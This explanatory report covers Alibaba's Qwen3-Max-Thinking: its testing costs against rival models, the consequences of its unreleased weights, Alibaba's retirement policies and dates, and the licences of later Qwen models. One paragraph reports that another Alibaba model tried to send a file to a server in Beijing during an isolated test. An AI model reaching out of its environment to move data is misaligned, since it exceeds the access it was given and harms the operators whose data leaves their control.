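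By a rough estimate, testing the January model cost about $635 in total if it used as many input tokens as the September version, or about $720 if it used as many as Kimi K2.5 (around 173 million, based on its bill).

| Model | Score | Cost of output | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest setting | 50 | Unknown | $2,322 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49 | Unknown | $1,510 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47 | $267 | $371 |
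| DeepSeek V3.2 | 42 | Unknown | Under $75 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 40 | $516 | About $635 to $720 (estimate) |
| Qwen3-Max, September version | 31 | $78 | $197 |

The Decoder reported the totals for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The DeepSeek figure is inferred from Artificial Analysis's statement that Kimi K2.5 cost more than five times as much to test.

Claude Opus 4.5 cost more than four times as much per token as Alibaba's model, but only a little over twice as much per completed test, because it used fewer tokens. Anthropic had promoted this efficiency at launch. It also let developers lower the model's "effort" setting to save more.

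GPT-5.2 cost at least three times as much to test as Alibaba's model, a wider gap than the list prices suggest. However, it was tested at its highest reasoning setting. OpenAI offered four lower settings, including one with no reasoning, so many customers would have paid less and probably got weaker results on hard problems.

### Which buyers got a good deal?

Companies already paying for GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 had the best reason to try Qwen3-Max-Thinking, especially for short, difficult questions that needed web research. Switching could cut their bills by more than half. But Qwen3-Max-Thinking was weaker overall in independent testing, so it made sense to compare it with their current model on their own work first.

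Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 were better first choices for buyers who mainly wanted low cost. Both had open weights. Kimi K2.5 also accepted images and video, and it had the same context window as Qwen3-Max-Thinking. A customer might still have preferred Qwen3-Max-Thinking to DeepSeek V3.2 for following complicated instructions, where it scored about ten points higher in Alibaba's figures.

Buyers who regularly sent long documents had little reason to choose Qwen3-Max-Thinking on price. Above 32K input tokens they could usually get GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro for less, and both had scored higher.

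The model compared better on price for customers who could use Alibaba's mainland China service. The 86 million output tokens would have cost about $123 there, less than half of what Kimi K2.5's output cost at Moonshot AI's dollar price. DeepSeek was still cheaper.

VentureBeat warned that firms with strict national security requirements might be wary of Alibaba's model, and the same concern would apply to DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. For American companies that could not consider Chinese services, the realistic way to save money was a smaller American model such as Gemini 3 Flash.

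These results date from January 2026, and newer models have since overtaken every model in the tables. Artificial Analysis has also changed the tests in its index, so the estimated score of 21 it gave Qwen3-Max-Thinking in October cannot be compared with the earlier 40. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*.

Moonshot AI kept its price advantage over Alibaba for at least one more generation. When The Decoder compared Qwen3.8-Max with Kimi K3, Kimi K3 scored one point higher and cost $0.86 per task, compared with $1.14 for Qwen3.8-Max.

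## What did it mean for users that the weights were not released?

Qwen3-Max-Thinking ran only on Alibaba's servers, so its users depended on Alibaba for price, privacy and continued access. They lost access when Alibaba withdrew the model from its API, probably on 10 October 2026, less than nine months after its January launch. In August, Alibaba had released the weights of a newer flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, its first open-weight Max model. It did not release the weights of Qwen3-Max-Thinking or of the next flagship, Qwen4-Max.

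### What customers could not do

A hospital with the weights could have run the model on a network with no internet connection, so that patient records never left the building. Alibaba's API did not offer this option. Its EU mode kept processing inside the EU, but on computers that Alibaba controlled, so a hospital using it had to rely on Alibaba's terms.

Few customers could have run this model themselves, though. At one byte per parameter, a compact format, its more than 1 trillion parameters need over 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Holding them would take at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each, plus memory to handle requests. A small software company would not have paid for that much hardware, though a bank might have.

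If the weights had been released, smaller customers would have benefited mostly through other hosts. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* argues this about the later, larger flagship, saying that few teams can run it, so the benefit comes from hosting companies that compete on price. Developers can also look for a host with better privacy terms, such as one that keeps no customer data.

The January model had resellers but no independent hosts. The reseller LLM Gateway advertised automatic fallback to another provider when one had problems, but it named only Alibaba Cloud as a provider for this model. PolyU's app also depended on Alibaba's platform to answer every question.

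Developers also could not modify the model on their own machines. With the weights, a law firm could train a model further on its past contracts or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. Users of the January model could change their instructions and settings, but changing the model itself would have needed Alibaba's help.

With the weights, outside researchers could have questioned the model without going through Alibaba's chat service, and found out whether its refusal to discuss Taiwan came from its training or from a filter.

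Data can still leave a company that runs a model on its own machines. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said that one of Alibaba's open models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment, as Stan reported. A company that controls the machines can block such attempts by restricting network access, but it has to set up those restrictions itself.

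Buyers who needed weights had good alternatives in Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and Alibaba released the weights of a large Qwen3.5 model three weeks after the launch. The closed weights did more harm to customers who had built and tested a product on the January model, because they could not keep the model.

### Which Qwen models were open

Withholding the weights was Alibaba's usual practice for its Max models. The company had offered them only through its own services since the line began in January 2025, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, while it released the weights of smaller models. The September 2025 version of Qwen3-Max was closed, as *Qwen3 Goes Big (and Smaller)* noted, and so was Qwen3.7-Max in May 2026.

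Most of the other Qwen models were open. These are the main releases of 2026, from Qwen's dated list and, for December, from news reports:

| Date | Weights released | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 February | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 397 billion |
| 24 February | Three more Qwen3.5 models | 27 to 122 billion |
| 2 March | Four small Qwen3.5 models | 0.8 to 9 billion |
| 16 and 22 April | Two Qwen3.6 models | 35 and 27 billion |
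| 12 August | Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, the open version of Qwen3.8-Max | 2.4 trillion |
| 14 August | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion |
| 4 December | Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion |

The first number in a model's name is its total number of parameters. The number after the A, if there is one, is how many parameters the model uses for each token.

Alibaba does not appear to have released the January model's weights. In August, Qwen said Qwen3.8 brought a Max-class model to open release "for the first time", so the January model's weights had not been released before then, and there is no sign that they have been since.

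### Why keep the flagship closed?

Alibaba does not seem to have said publicly why it didn't release the January model's weights. A fairly obvious commercial reason is that other companies can't sell the same model without them.

In February 2026, Alibaba charged International customers about three to five times as much as mainland customers for the same snapshot. If the weights had been public, a hosting company in Singapore or the United States could have run the model and charged something in between, and Alibaba would have found it hard to keep the price gap.

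Alibaba also had reasons to release the weights. Lv (2026), in *Alibaba Will Make Max AI Model Open Source for First Time*, cites analysts who say that open weights can make a model harder to earn money from but easier to adopt, especially overseas and on other companies' clouds and hardware. Lv adds that good open models make it difficult for sellers of closed models to keep prices high. By that reasoning, Alibaba was already losing some of the benefit of keeping its flagship closed, because DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were giving away strong models.

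Lv explains the change in August as a response to those rivals, which had won customers with cheap, open models. The timing fits, since Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8-Max within days after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the best-performing open model.

Releasing small models and selling the large one can also work as a sales strategy. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) argues that the free 27-billion-parameter model attracts developers, some of whom will pay for Max as their projects grow. Alibaba has the audience for this, with more than 3 billion downloads of Qwen models by its own count. But the strategy is eWeek's interpretation, and developers who outgrow a small Qwen model can move to Kimi or DeepSeek instead.

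### How much notice customers got

Alibaba's rules for withdrawing models changed while the January model was on sale, or shortly before or after. Alibaba Cloud's *Model deprecation* (2025) sets out the older rules and Alibaba Cloud's *Model decommissioning policy* the ones in force by late November 2026:

| | Older policy | Policy in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice for a dated snapshot | 30 days | 3 months |
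| Notice for an undated name | 3 months | 3 months |
| Notice for a preview | Not specified | 14 days |
| New users | Not specified | No access once Alibaba announces the retirement |

The older policy treated snapshots as less dependable than undated names, which was awkward for developers who had chosen a snapshot for its stability. The newer policy counts both as "stable" models.

Under both policies, Alibaba may start lowering a model's rate limits as soon as it announces the model's retirement. If a customer has negotiated a higher limit, Alibaba first resets it to the default. A busy product could therefore start to fail well before the model is retired.

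Under the older policy, Alibaba emailed only customers who had used the model in the previous three months. A company that ran a report twice a year could have missed the warning unless it checked Alibaba's website. After the final date, requests fail. Alibaba does not redirect them to a newer model, so the developer has to choose a replacement, test it and change the model name in the program.

Alibaba said it typically kept a snapshot for a month after the next release, but it often kept them longer. The January 2025 snapshot of Qwen-Max, for example, lasted more than 15 months. Alibaba retired it on 13 May 2026, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Notice on the Decommissioning of Selected Historical Snapshot Models*.

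### When did the January model stop working?

The most likely retirement date is 10 October 2026, but Alibaba's notices do not confirm it. Alibaba's policy lists a batch of retirements for that day but links to six announcements instead of naming the models.

Alibaba's price list of 8 September 2026 still included the January snapshot for both Singapore and Beijing, but the list of 27 November did not. Alibaba removes a model's documentation when the service ends, so the snapshot had probably stopped working by late November.

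Resellers gave several dates:

| Date in 2026 | Who gave it | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July | LLM Gateway | The January snapshot |
| 8 September | EmpirioLabs, in June | qwen3-max in Singapore |
| 9 October | OpenRouter | Qwen3-Max-Thinking |
| 10 October | EmpirioLabs, in September | qwen3-max-preview in Singapore |

OpenRouter's date of 9 October and Alibaba's of 10 October probably refer to the same moment, because Alibaba's notices set retirements for midnight in China, when it is still the previous day in Europe and America. EmpirioLabs' *Qwen3 Max Preview* also gives 10 October for a related model, which suggests that Alibaba withdrew several versions of Qwen3-Max together.

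The July date is harder to explain. Alibaba Cloud's *Notice on the Decommissioning of Certain Historical Mainline Models* announced retirements for 7 July, but it promotes Qwen3.5 Flash models as replacements, so it probably covered cheaper models than Max. A second notice with the same title, for 13 July, names six models, none of which is the January snapshot. LLM Gateway may have stopped selling the model early. It continued to advertise a starting price of $0.36 per million input tokens, the mainland price, so it may have dropped only the Singapore service.

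Alibaba may have given EmpirioLabs the September date and later postponed the retirement. Its policy allows postponements, and its record of past retirements has no September batch. The 8 September price list can't rule out the date by itself, because it is from the same day.

For each region, then, the evidence supports the following:

- **Singapore:** 10 October is likely, because it fits both Alibaba's batch and OpenRouter's date.
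- **Beijing:** 10 October is plausible, because the May and 13 July notices covered Beijing and Singapore together, but no reseller's date confirms it.
- **Frankfurt and Hong Kong:** the date is unknown. Alibaba offered the snapshot in both places in April and had dropped it from the price list by 27 November.

If the 10 October date is right and the three-month rule applied, Alibaba closed the model to new users by 10 July at the latest, less than six months after its launch. A company that discovered the model later in the summer would have been too late to start using it.

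These dates apply to the API. Alibaba's retirement policy covers Model Studio, not the chat service, now called Qwen Studio. Qwen describes the chat service as free and open to all and promotes Qwen3.8 there, but it is unclear whether users could still select the January model at the end of 2026.

### The Qwen3.8-Max weights

Alibaba made Qwen3.8-Max available through its API on 2 August 2026 and released the weights ten days later. The downloadable version, Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, has fewer features than the one Alibaba sells, according to Qwen's description of the model:

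| | Alibaba's API | Downloadable version |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text, images and video | Text only |
| Context window | 1 million tokens | 262,144 tokens, extendable to about 1 million |
| Thinking | On or off | Always on |
| Alibaba's built-in tools | Yes | No |

*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* says the downloadable weights do not support the million-token window. Qwen specifies that the model handles 262,144 tokens as supplied, and that developers who want more have to extend the window themselves.

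Most of these limits would have made little difference to former users of the January model, which also handled only text and had the same 262,144-token window. But they could no longer turn thinking off. Developers who had used the January model for quick, direct answers would now wait for reasoning every time, although a "low" setting shortens it.

The newer model also did better in Alibaba's own tests. It scored 43.6 on Humanity's Last Exam without tools, compared with 30.2 for the January model, and 82.8 on the instruction-following test IFBench, compared with 70.9. But at one byte per parameter, it needs about 2,400 gigabytes of memory, more than twice as much as a model with 1 trillion parameters. That is the capacity of 30 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

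Alibaba wrote its own licence for the weights. It lets most users run and change the model, and sell products based on it, at no charge, with two main conditions. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. Companies that sell access to the model, or that sell a general AI assistant for coding or office work, need a separate licence from Alibaba if their revenue exceeds $50 million in any 12 months.

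The second condition does not apply to internal use, so a car manufacturer with billions in revenue could run the model for its own engineers without asking Alibaba. eWeek's conclusion that "any truly successful enterprise eventually pays a toll" is therefore too broad. The condition is aimed at companies that would compete with Alibaba's own API and its coding and office products.

It also limits the competition among hosts that open weights normally bring. Large cloud providers are the best equipped to run a model of this size, but their revenue is far above $50 million, so they would have to negotiate with Alibaba first. Customers who hoped for a much cheaper host therefore had to rely on smaller firms.

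A service such as OpenRouter would need no licence to forward requests to Qwen3.8-Max if Alibaba defines selling access as it does in its licence for another model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. That licence uses the same categories, and under it, merely passing requests to a model hosted by someone else does not count as selling access. A large company running Qwen3.8-Max for OpenRouter would still need a licence. The Flash-Next licence is stricter in that it has no revenue threshold, so even a small company needs Alibaba's permission to sell access to that model.

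### Qwen4-Max stayed closed

On 16 November 2026, three months after releasing the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, Alibaba returned to its earlier practice and launched Qwen4-Max without open weights. Stan contrasts this with "earlier Qwen flagships", but Qwen3.8-Max was the only earlier Max model whose weights Alibaba had released.

Alibaba did not mention any plan to release the Qwen4-Max weights in its launch post, according to PyTorchKR. It promised to open smaller Qwen4 models instead, and the first, Qwen4-35B-A3B, followed on 4 December. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes it as a model for coding and running on local machines.

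The small model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, has a standard Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use without the revenue limits on Qwen3.8-Max. It uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time, and a compressed version runs on a single consumer graphics card, according to 凤凰网's *阿里正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026). It also accepts images and up to a million tokens of context, neither of which Qwen3-Max-Thinking, the January flagship, could handle.
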